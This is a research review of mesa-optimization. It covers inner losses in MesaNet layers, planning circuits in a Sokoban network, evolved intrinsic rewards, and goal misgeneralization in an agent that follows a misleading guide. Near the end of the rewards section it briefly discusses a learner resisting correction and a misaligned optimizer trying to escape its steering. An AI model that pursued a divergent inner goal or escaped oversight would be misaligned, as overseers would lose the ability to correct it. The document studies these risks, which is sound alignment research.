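MesaNet belongs to a family of test-time-training layers, which adjust a small model held in the network's memory while the permanent weights stay frozen. Many of these layers differ mainly in their inner loss. Linear attention follows from the loss −ywx, and DeltaNet follows from squared error on the latest item. Suppose both start with a slope of zero and a step size of 1, and the pair (1, 2) comes twice. Linear attention adds 2 to its slope both times and predicts 4 for an input of 1. DeltaNet adds 2 the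 first time, has no error to correct the second time, and predicts 2. Designers can therefore replace the inner loss and keep most of the architecture, which is retargetability in a fairly literal sense, although they retrain the network from scratch each time. The mesa-layer itself is less flexible because the way it is solved relies on the loss being quadratic.

The inner loss of these networks is written in the program, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. Programmers wrote the optimizer and the form of the loss, and training determines the keys and values, whereas in the work of Andrychowicz and co-authors training found the update rule. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves connect these networks to mesa-optimization, and say that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. These objectives vary widely. In nearly every layer, the problems for one or two heads become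 harder to solve as the text gets longer, while those for the other heads stay easy.

The inner loss differs from the training loss by design. The training loss measures how well the whole network predicts the next token, while a layer's inner loss measures how well a matrix maps keys to values, neither of which has to correspond to words. A layer could fit its values perfectly and contribute nothing to the prediction if those values were useless. The fit becomes useful because training adjusts the keys and values until reducing the inner loss helps the network predict the next token.

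Divergence between an inner objective and the training objective is therefore not alarming in itself, since MesaNet contains many such divergences and works because of them. The fear in 2019 was that a system would use its skill to produce unintended outcomes, but a mesa-layer can lower its loss only by changing Φ. It cannot change the text it is given or favour texts that are easier to fit. In unfamiliar conditions its keys and values may no longer suit the task, so the network predicts badly, much as the 2023 networks did with their false pairs.

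An agent that chose its own data could lower the inner loss by seeking out predictable surroundings, if it chose its actions by their effect on that loss. The mesa-layer doesn't do this, but developers could train a network made of such layers to act. Knowing exactly what kind of loss each layer minimizes would tell them very little about which outcomes the network as a whole selects for. A goal could depend on how the layers work together, or on the ordinary layers between them, for which no one has written down a criterion.

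## A Sokoban network that plans

Transformers that fit a regression learn from their context but do little that resembles a search among options. By contrast, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban seems to search for solutions, although nobody trained it to learn new tasks.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. They used model-free reinforcement learning and gave the network neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind.

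Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One of their criteria was that a planner should do better with more time to think. To test this, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and the success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%.

The network receives no new information during these steps, because it sees the whole board from the beginning and the reward is not among its inputs. Unlike a learned learning algorithm, it improves with computation alone. If that computation is a search, then training can produce search without producing a learning algorithm.

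### Why waiting helps

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI trained a replica with 1.29 million weights. Its reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every move. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly.

The extra time mostly prevents greedy mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it placed the first box about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one such level, it moved one box aside and then blocked a second box while pushing a third to its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

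The network also gains time to plan by often walking in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although each step lowers its reward by 0.1. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more and walked in circles less. Training seems to have reinforced the delay because it allows a better first push. The network may not represent that it is delaying, since a probe for whether it was walking in a circle performed poorly.

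### Reading the plan and changing it

Behaviour alone cannot show that the network plans, because more time could also help a network that does not. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, the post that announced the replica, asked whether the network might only be using the time to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a similar network. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. They trained linear probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Together,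 the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate over five thinking steps, and sometimes the network dropped an obvious but blocked route for a longer one.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these routes by changing them. A linear probe has 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding the weights for "never" to a square's 32 numbers makes the network represent that no box will leave that square. They built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the network's representation to erase the short route and add the first move of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of tests and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of tests, respectively.

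In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual pushes on standard difficult levels. They succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when they counted success in any alternative direction that did not obviously trap the box. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

These results show that the network has a plan and acts on it, but not how it chooses the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

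### How routes grow and compete

A year later, several of the same researchers traced the mechanism through the weights in *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They examined all 96 channels of the replica's memory, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high values mark squares that a box or the player will leave in a particular direction. To test whether these channels carry the plan, they removed what the channels had stored from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

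The network builds routes from both ends. Its first layers mark a push on the square of each box and another just before each target. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, then copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. If a box must move seven squares to the right, the network needs a mark on each of the seven squares from which it will push the box. It starts with the first and last. One extension from each end adds the second and sixth, another adds the third and fifth, and a third fills the gap. Working from the box alone would take six extensions. Other kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so a route normally turns only when it can no longer go straight. Walls and targets produce negative signals that stop the extension.

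Where two routes leave the same square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and found both in the network's memory at first. One soon displaced the other, but when the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed.

The same kernels let the network back out of a dead end. A route that runs into a wall gets a negative value there, and the kernels carry this value back to the last fork, where the network can switch to another branch. When the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of cases in the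 channels for imminent moves.

This answers the commenter's question better than the probes could. The network stores alternative partial routes, extends them by rules that match how boxes move, and discards those that fail. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. A version of the study appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

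### What plays the part of an objective

A conventional planner has a component that scores each outcome, for example by counting the boxes on targets. An engineer could replace this component without changing the rest of the planner. The Sokoban network has at least three things that might correspond to it.

The first is its estimate of future reward. Training uses it to measure whether a move turned out better than expected, but the trained network does not need it to choose moves. In 2024, a probe that read the whole memory could recover the estimate almost perfectly. Probes on single squares did worse, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of scores for rival plans in them. They think the network computes the estimate by counting the squares the player will step on. If so, the estimate depends on a plan the network has already chosen.

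The network also represents where the targets are, in eight channels that mark mostly targets. The signals that start and stop routes depend on target positions, so if the targets move, the routes will lead somewhere else. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR.AI experiment that found a simpler case of this in a network that connects any two points in a maze. The post calls that network "technically a learned optimizer", but with a very limited range of goals.

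Moving a target changes where the boxes should go but leaves the criterion for success the same, just as a car's route planner still minimizes travel time when the driver enters a new address. To make the Sokoban network gather boxes in corners or keep them off targets, an engineer would probably have to change the weights that start routes and those that stop them, in several layers, because the mechanism found so far has no single part that could be replaced to change the goal.

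The best candidate is the strength of the marks in the path channels, because it determines which route the network keeps. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this strength to a value function, which in a conventional planner estimates how good a position is. But a route's strength does not measure the reward it will bring. They showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its marks reached the target with greater strength. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two short, the network chose the shorter one.

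The training reward subtracts a penalty for every step, so the six extra pushes would reduce the total reward by at least 0.6. But nothing in the path channels measures length. The network usually finds short routes because marks spread one square at a time and a short route tends to connect first. One could say that the network prefers whichever route connects first, or that it prefers short routes but finds them imperfectly. The first description fits the mechanism better, since the researchers could not find a preference for short routes in the path channels.

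Another failure suggests that the network does not check its plans against the final position either. In one level, it tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. A planner that counted filled targets would score this plan below one that used two targets, although it might still fail if it never generated the better plan. The network plans for each box separately, and the separate routes usually combine to solve the level.

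On larger boards, the network pursues the right targets but mostly fails because it can't extend its plans far enough. It has trouble with long zigzag corridors because its marks fade after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied certain recurrent weights by 1.2, the largest corridor level the network could solve grew from 15-by-15 to 25-by-25.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative", citing the network's planning process and learned value function. They contrast the network with transformers that fit regressions, which they consider hardly agentic. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the slightly more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

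The case that the network searches is much stronger than the case that it has an objective. Unlike the regression layer, the network compares alternatives. But the 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and here the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, while many kernels together determine which route is stronger. Read strictly, the definition makes the network a searcher without an explicit objective. If any internal quantity that decides between plans counts as an objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs slightly from its reward.

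The interventions do not show that the objective can be retargeted. When Bush and colleagues forced a box to take the long way, it still ended on a target, so they had changed only its route. The network tends to return to a better plan when the interference stops, as one would expect of a system with a goal, but a distributed set of rules for building routes would do the same.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes to the board sometimes change its route for no apparent reason. The team hopes the network will help researchers learn to identify a model's goal, which is a step beyond finding its plans. They still found that the network does not count the length of its routes, which would be hard to notice in ordinary play. Researchers can therefore find a difference between the training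 objective and a network's own criterion without first isolating that criterion as a separate part.

### Search learned from a final reward

A theoretical result separates search from a represented goal even more sharply. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that explores a hidden tree. At each step, the agent observes only whether it is at a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and it receives a reward only at the goal.

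They proved that a simplified transformer can learn depth-first search from this reward alone. One attention head tracks which branches the agent has tried at the current fork, and another detects dead ends and sends the agent back. In the proof, the network is trained on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, after which it also succeeds on deeper ones. Unlike the Sokoban network, which compares routes before moving, this agent searches by moving. It also learns from experience, in the limited sense that it remembers which places it has ruled out.

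In Yang and colleagues' hand-built version of the circuit, every weight that would respond to the label "goal" is zero. The circuit doesn't need these weights because the environment ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal. Reward shapes what the agent does at forks and dead ends. Inspecting this circuit would reveal no representation of the goal, even though the agent reliably reaches it.

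If some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, and later rewards count for less, the best policy tries the most likely branches first. Suppose the goal is behind the left branch 70% of the time and behind the right branch 30% of the time, each one move away. Starting on the left takes one move if the goal is there and three if it isn't, or 1.6 on average, while starting on the right takes 2.4. Without a penalty for delay, both orders would earn the same reward, since both eventually find the goal. The order that training selects therefore depends on both the odds and the penalty for delay. But as with the two lever-pulling agents, a larger reward on the left could produce the same order with even odds.

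## Learners whose reward signal was itself evolved or trained

Researchers who looked inside the Sokoban network found no separate part that scores outcomes. Animals do seem to have one. Hunger, pain and sweetness change an animal's later behavior, and an animal does not have to learn that pain is bad. Natural selection produced both the ability to learn and the signals that direct it, so brains are learned learners with their own reward. Whether other learned learners should have one depends on what such a reward is good for.

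### Evolution and brains

An animal cannot learn from its own fitness, meaning its success at leaving descendants, because it is dead by the time its line has flourished or died out. The computer scientist David Ackley told Kevin Kelly, who was writing *Out of Control*, that he was looking for the least informative teacher possible and his answer was death. A death gives no hint about which of thousands of earlier choices was the mistake.

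An animal's senses supply far more information, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information reflects only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Selection can turn part of it into a signal to learn from. An animal born with a taste for sugar gets feedback within seconds on whether something was worth eating, because sweetness was associated with calories in its ancestors' environment. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) similarly describes evolution as slowly changing the internal reward function, while learning quickly adjusts behaviour to bring more pleasure and less pain.

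Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate how a training objective and an inner objective can differ. In their analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and selects roughly for the spread of an organism's genes. Plants and most other organisms only carry out heuristics that selection has tuned. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and few people's goals include making their genes more common. People can therefore do things that are new in evolutionary history, such as building computers, and can do badly by evolution's standard, for instance by deciding not to have children. In a footnote, they warn that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. One example can show that selection by one criterion can produce an optimizer with another,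 but not that it usually does.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes this picture, arguing that humans are an enormous success by evolution's own measure and that there seems to be no archaeological record of a species that became too intelligent to reproduce. The post concedes that people would not be around to discuss the matter if brains had failed badly enough. Its argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a different inner objective must lead to disaster, but Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that the two objectives differ.

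Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, drew another lesson from brains. In a steered optimizer, programmers write a learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and makes plans, and a second layer monitors it and sends it rewards. The learner infers what the rewards are associated with and adopts those things as goals. Byrnes thinks the neocortex is such a learner and the regions beneath it steer it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his steering subsystem as mostly hardwired. For example, someone who tries a new food and loves it has acquired a goal, and may plan a trip to a different shop to get more. Programmers, like genes, might have to instill goals through rewards. A learner that starts from nothing has no concept of a paperclip, so nobody can write "make paperclips" into its code as a goal.

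Byrnes divides the gap between fitness and human goals into two. Reward signals differ from fitness, since sex is pleasant whether or not it produces children. A person's goals can also differ from their reward signals. In Byrnes's example, someone refuses a drug that would bring a strong reward because they fear addiction, using foresight to stop the reward from giving them a new goal.

Byrnes thought steered optimizers were at least about as likely to lead to highly capable AI as the setup Hubinger and his co-authors described, partly because evolution needs decades to test a single human genome. Developers train language models and then freeze them, which is closer to the setup Hubinger and his co-authors described.

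### An inherited evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated agents that learned from an inherited way of evaluating their situation. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the simulation in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places, and each had two small networks. An evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was, using weights that were set by its genes and did not change during its life. An action network chose the agent's moves, using weights that started at values set by the genes and changed with learning. At every step, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one, and a rise reinforced the last move while a fall weakened it. The agents received no external reward. Those with enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and those that starved or met a predator died.

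Such an evaluation is hard to get right. Suppose it rates a situation 0.6 when food is next to the agent and 0.4 when there is none in sight. Moving next to food raises the rating, which strengthens the habit of approaching it. But eating makes the food disappear, and the fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would teach the agent not to eat. A useful evaluation must therefore also give a higher rating when the agent's energy store is full, by enough to outweigh that fall.

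Populations lasted longest when their agents both evolved and learned. Populations that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The success of learning alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents survived because they inherited good values, since without evolution, selection had not shaped their evaluation networks.

For *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation because the original report omitted many settings and all statistical tests. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

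| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning from an unselected evaluation thus added about 110 steps over fixed random networks, and evolution added only about 60 more. Perhaps any learning helps because it gets agents to stop repeating useless actions, such as walking into a wall. The limit of 2,000 steps may also have given evolution too little time. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft rules helped more than evolution did, raising the average for evolution and learning together to 1,277.

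In the original runs, the inherited evaluation mattered for a while. Early on, the genes that made nearby food seem good hardly varied across the population, while the genes for initial behaviour varied widely. Later this reversed. Agents now approached food from birth instead of having to learn to, so mutations in the evaluation did less harm. Ackley and Littman took this for a version of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a trait keeps a population alive until the trait becomes innate. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed it. If this interpretation is right, the later agents could have carried a poor evaluation that didn't show in their behaviour but would have misled them as soon as they had to learn something new.

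### The best reward for a limited learner

Given a measure of fitness, which reward should a learner have? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this precise. For a given learner and a given range of environments, the best reward function is

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

where h is the history of one lifetime in a randomly drawn environment, lived by a learner with reward r, and F(h) is the fitness it achieves. One candidate for r is fitness itself, so the best reward can never lead to less fitness than that one does. It can lead to far more, as a foraging experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), shows.

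A bird lives for 10,000 steps in a 3-by-3 grid, whose rows are three corridors that join on the left. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor, and the bird sees it only on reaching that square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. At every step, the bird updates a model of its world from the frequencies it has observed and follows the best plan according to that model. The model's one flaw is that it treats what the bird currently sees as everything there is to know, so it cannot represent where the bird has already looked.

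Suppose first that the bird is rewarded only for eating, and that it eats its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now predicts a worm there on every visit. When the bird goes back and finds nothing, the estimated probability drops to 1/2, then to 1/3 after another empty visit, but it never reaches zero. The bird has not eaten in any other corridor, so the model gives those no value, and the top corridor always has the highest value. The new worm is in another corridor, and no worm can appear in the top corridor until the bird eats that one. Birds with this reward averaged 1.1 worms in a lifetime, while birds that moved at random averaged 60.5.

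Singh and his co-authors then searched for a better reward, in which the bird could also earn something for doing what it had not done recently. The best one they found was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action that the bird repeats at once earns nothing for novelty. One that it last took 100 steps ago earns 0.98, more than six times the reward for a meal. Birds with this reward averaged 408.7 worms, although their models were just as flawed and still predicted worms where there could be none.

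An observer would correctly conclude that these birds' reward favors novelty over food. This preference compensates for their inability to remember which corridor ends they have checked since their last meal. A bird that could remember this could eat about 1,150 worms with food as its only reward, since getting from the end of one corridor to the end of another takes five or six steps. Singh and colleagues note more generally that fitness alone would be a good enough reward for a learner with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and an adequate representation of it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, likewise treats internal rewards as a remedy for an agent's limitations.

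A learner may also be short of time. In another experiment, food was in closed boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised the agent 0.05 for each hungry step, but only 0.01 if a box was half-open. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while the boxes were still empty, and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Other reward functions made the boxes so attractive that the agents rarely ate.

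A third experiment helps to explain why selection might produce a reward function instead of fixed behaviour. Only eating increased fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Food and water were in different corners of a 6-by-6 grid, and their locations varied between lifetimes. The best reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and it penalized thirst although drinking did not itself increase fitness. Specifying behaviour directly would have required a move for each of 144 situations in each of 12 layouts, or 1,728 moves. The same four numbers worked in every layout, and the agent learned which moves to make. But the numbers had to be well balanced. Fitness was highest when being thirsty reduced a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, and agents with a much larger penalty drank too much and ate too little.

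In these experiments, programmers wrote the learning algorithm and a search found the reward, the reverse of what Andrychowicz and co-authors did. A learned objective therefore does not require a learned learning algorithm.

### Rewards and update rules found by training

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), Houthooft and co-authors evolved a loss function computed from a learner's recent experience. Each learner adjusted its policy by gradient descent to reduce this loss, and evolution favoured losses whose learners ended up with high reward. Learners learned faster with the evolved loss than with a standard method on several families of tasks, and the loss also worked on some tasks outside the training range.

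In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, published two years later, Zeyu Zheng, Singh and their co-authors used gradient descent to train a reward function over many lifetimes, so that learners that followed it would collect as much of the ordinary reward as possible. The trained function captured when to explore and when to exploit. It also remained useful when the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions or gave the function to a different kind of learner. Since the function can be moved from one learner to another, it is clearly a distinct part. The researchers concluded that a reward can store what to aim for, while a policy stores how to act.

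Other researchers have trained the update rule and left the reward to the environment. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) name Learned Policy Gradient (2020) as a pioneering example in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* At each step, this rule computes how to change the agent from the reward, a marker for the end of an episode, the probability of the chosen action and some of the agent's own predictions.

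Junhyuk Oh, who had led that work, and his co-authors took the approach much further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). A network reads a stretch of an agent's experience, including the rewards, and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Programmers did not define what every prediction should mean. The discovered rule outperformed every existing rule on a standard set of Atari games and beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. The most successful of these learned algorithms therefore needs no reward of its own, because it trains the agent on whatever reward the environment gives. A developer who wants an agent to pursue something else can change that reward.

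### When an inner reward pays

These cases suggest that a separate inner reward helps when the outer signal is absent, late or sparse during learning, and is unnecessary when the learner receives the reward as an input, as RL² agents do. Demski gives two reasons for an inner learner, but only the first is a reason to give it a separate reward. If outer rewards are sparse, an inner learner that generates its own rewards gets feedback sooner, as happened with the reward for opening empty boxes. If outer training is merely too slow, a faster inner learner helps, but it can learn from the ordinary reward.

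Even without an outer signal, an inner reward can guide learning only if the learner observes some clue that accompanied the outer reward during training, as sweetness accompanied calories. The bandit networks that lost their reward input had no such clue, because nothing else a bandit player observes is related to the payout, so an inner reward could not have helped them.

Even a learner that receives the outer reward sometimes needs an inner one. The bird with the plain fitness reward received it at every meal and still did far worse than chance. Its designers gave it a flawed way of learning, and the search could change only the reward, so it had to compensate for the flaw through the reward. By contrast, training an RL² agent can change the whole learning procedure, so a habit of exploring can become part of the policy. An inner reward is therefore most useful when the rest of the learner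 cannot change. Evolution may have been in a similar position, if it was easier to change what a brain finds rewarding than how it learns.

Sparse outer rewards also make a good inner reward harder to find, because only the outer rewards can select it. Singh and his co-authors simulated many lifetimes for each of thousands of candidate inner rewards, and evolution has had vastly more lifetimes. Demski's first reason seems weaker for a network that gets little reward of any kind in training, unless the same inner reward is useful on so many tasks that even weak signals from each add up.

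The condition concerns whether a reward is useful. Training may still produce one that a network does not need, or fail to produce one that would help. In every experiment described here, the designers decided where a reward or loss would go, and a search determined its content. Brains are the only case here in which selection produced the separate part as well as its content, so they are most of the evidence for anyone who expects ordinary training to do the same.

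### When the environment changes

Suppose that worms now always reappear in the corridor where the bird has just eaten. The bird rewarded only for food used to starve, but now it will stay there and eat at every step. The bird with the better reward would get 0.147 a step by doing that, because repeating an action has no novelty. It would get 0.94 a step by touring the grid, because about 20 steps would then pass before it repeated anything. So it will learn exactly where the food is and keep leaving it. A network with a bad prior about coins improves after enough flips, but more experience only makes this bird better at pursuing novelty. The bird therefore has an inner objective in a much fuller sense than a network that fits a line to data.

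Part of a reward may be almost arbitrary because it makes little difference in the training environments. In the grid with food and water, the best reward gave 1.0 to an agent that had just eaten and was thirsty, and 0.5 to one that had just eaten and was not. Only about one meal in ten left the agent thirsty, since thirsty agents could not eat. If the search had settled on −1 for that state, the average reward for a meal would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.35, and the agent would probably have behaved much as before. But if thirst stopped interfering with eating, the agent with 1.0 would stay beside the food permanently, which would now be ideal, while the agent with −1 would keep walking to the water before it ate. The two rewards are like the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" in mazes where every door is red.

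A reward can also fail when the environment stays the same. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to reproduce and learned from a reward based on energy. The agents lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem. The researchers had chosen the energy reward themselves, and it left out mating, which fitness depends on.

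Selection can correct a bad inner reward, but only over many lifetimes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) studies this slower adaptation in reinforcement learners whose rewards keep evolving. A trained and frozen network gets no such correction unless its developers train it again. A capable learner might also resist correction. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a misaligned steered optimizer would have an incentive to escape its steering as fast as possible, so it might make a clumsy attempt before it was strong enough to succeed. Byrnes was reluctant to rely on this, because a system might not understand its steering signals until it could already plan around them skilfully.

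## An agent that kept following a misleading guide

The foraging birds leave their food because of an explicit reward function. Most trained networks don't come with such a formula, so when one fails, observers have to infer from its behaviour whether it has the wrong goal, the wrong expectations or no goal at all. All three explanations fit an agent that DeepMind trained in 2022, the clearest case of a learned learning algorithm going wrong.

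### Learning a route from a guide

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) placed the agent in simulated landscapes with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in a repeating order that changed every episode, and it was not told the order. It received a reward of 1 for the first sphere it entered and for each correct sphere after that, and a reward of −1 for each wrong one. The reverse order was also correct, so with five spheres a random guess at the order had a one in twelve chance of being right.

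The agent could learn the order from a bot that the designers had programmed to know it. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits to the spheres, not for following the bot. It also received its latest reward as an input, as the bandit networks did. The bot appeared and disappeared at random during an episode (the researchers call this expert dropout), so the agent had to remember the route. An auxiliary loss, an extra training objective, trained the agent to predict the bot's relative position from its own memory. Without this loss, the agent treated the bot as background noise and scored nothing. Without any bot, it learned to avoid the spheres.

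With its weights frozen, the trained agent could follow a bot or a recorded human player through an unfamiliar world and repeat the route after the guide had left. In 1,000 trials, every lap it completed went in the direction the guide had demonstrated, although the opposite direction would have given the same reward. The agent therefore has a learned learning algorithm that uses the demonstration as its feedback.

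In a simpler training run, set in a small, flat world that never became harder, the agent learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order alone by trying spheres. For the main agent, the researchers made the worlds harder as it improved. It never reached the last stage and could not solve the task when no bot was present. Training can thus produce an agent that learns from rewards in this game, but the tests below used the main agent.

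### The anti-expert

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the bot with an anti-expert, which always goes to a wrong sphere next and never disappears. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. An agent that follows such a guide for ten visits gets 1 for the first sphere and −1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1. The trained agent scored far below a random policy, even though it received every penalty as an input.

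Bhoopchand and his co-authors had seen similar failures. When a bot showed the correct route for 900 steps and then a wrong one, the agent kept following the bot. When a bot showed a wrong route from the start and then left, the agent kept repeating it.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was also a failure outside the training conditions, but here the agent lost its competence, and it hurt its score less than when it competently followed the anti-expert.

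Shah and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by defining goal misgeneralization in terms of capabilities and behaviour. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning, such as a prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent any goal, whereas pseudo-alignment requires an inner objective.

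Whether the agent meets this definition is less clear than it seems. The intended behaviour is to notice the penalties, leave the guide and search for the right order, but this agent could not find the order without a bot. The simpler training run suggests that a little tuning might teach it to, but this would need testing. Still, the agent could have avoided most of its losses by staying out of the spheres, which doesn't require knowing the order.

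### Three explanations

A goal of following its partner would explain why the agent kept following the anti-expert despite the penalties, but not why, when the partner disappears, the agent repeats the route instead of looking for the partner. To explain both, the goal would have to be something like going where the partner goes or, once the partner is gone, where it went.

Alternatively, the goal may be reward, combined with an implicit prior that gives misleading guides zero probability. The bot in training was always right about the order, so a Bayes-optimal learner would have this prior. Even a slight doubt would have been enough to make the agent stop following the bot. Suppose it gave misleading guides a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose it also expected a penalty on 1% of visits when following a good guide, through its own mistakes, and on every visit after the first when following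 a misleading one. After one penalty, the odds that the guide was misleading would be about 1 to 10. After two, they would be about 10 to 1. With a prior of zero, they stay at zero. In training, a penalty in the bot's presence presumably meant that the agent had entered the wrong sphere by mistake, and the best response was to return to the bot.

If this explanation is right, the agent will use rewards wherever the guide leaves something open. An agent without a guide should therefore experiment, but this one did not do so successfully. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because an agent can have reward as its goal and lack the skill to find it.

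Finally, the agent may have only a copying rule, which turns the bot's current or remembered path into movements without scoring outcomes. Rewards would then make no difference to its behaviour during an episode. This is also the simplest explanation for why the agent followed the bot that changed its route after 900 steps, since a copying rule would follow the new route regardless of earlier rewards. By then the agent had a rewarded order in memory, and the order never changes within an episode. If it was pursuing reward and considered guides infallible, it had to give up either its certainty about the guide or its certainty that the order was fixed, and its prior did not determine which.

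*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version of the work, also describes a neuron in the agent's network that becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the visit brings a reward. The agent therefore registers its visits separately from their rewards, but one neuron is not enough evidence that the rest of the network ignores reward. Overall, a copying rule seems the simplest explanation, since it doesn't require the agent to have a goal or a belief about guides.

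### Why training could not decide, and what could

While a reliable bot is in view, an agent that pursues reward, one that wants to follow the bot and one that merely copies it can all make the same moves and earn the same score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where behaviour in training cannot distinguish two goals. More episodes with reliable bots would not have removed the ambiguity. The reward input also added little while the bot was visible, so gradient descent exerted little pressure to connect it to the agent's movements, whereas the bandit networks could not play without it.

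Other experiments could separate the explanations. In one, a reliable bot would visit three of five spheres, in the order A, B, C, and then be removed for good. The agent would not know whether D or E comes next. An agent that learns from rewards would try D after C and, if that brought a penalty, try E first on the next lap. A copier would keep circling the three spheres it had seen, and an agent whose goal was to follow would search for the bot. The reliability of guides doesn't matter here, so a bad prior about them could not hide an agent's interest in reward.

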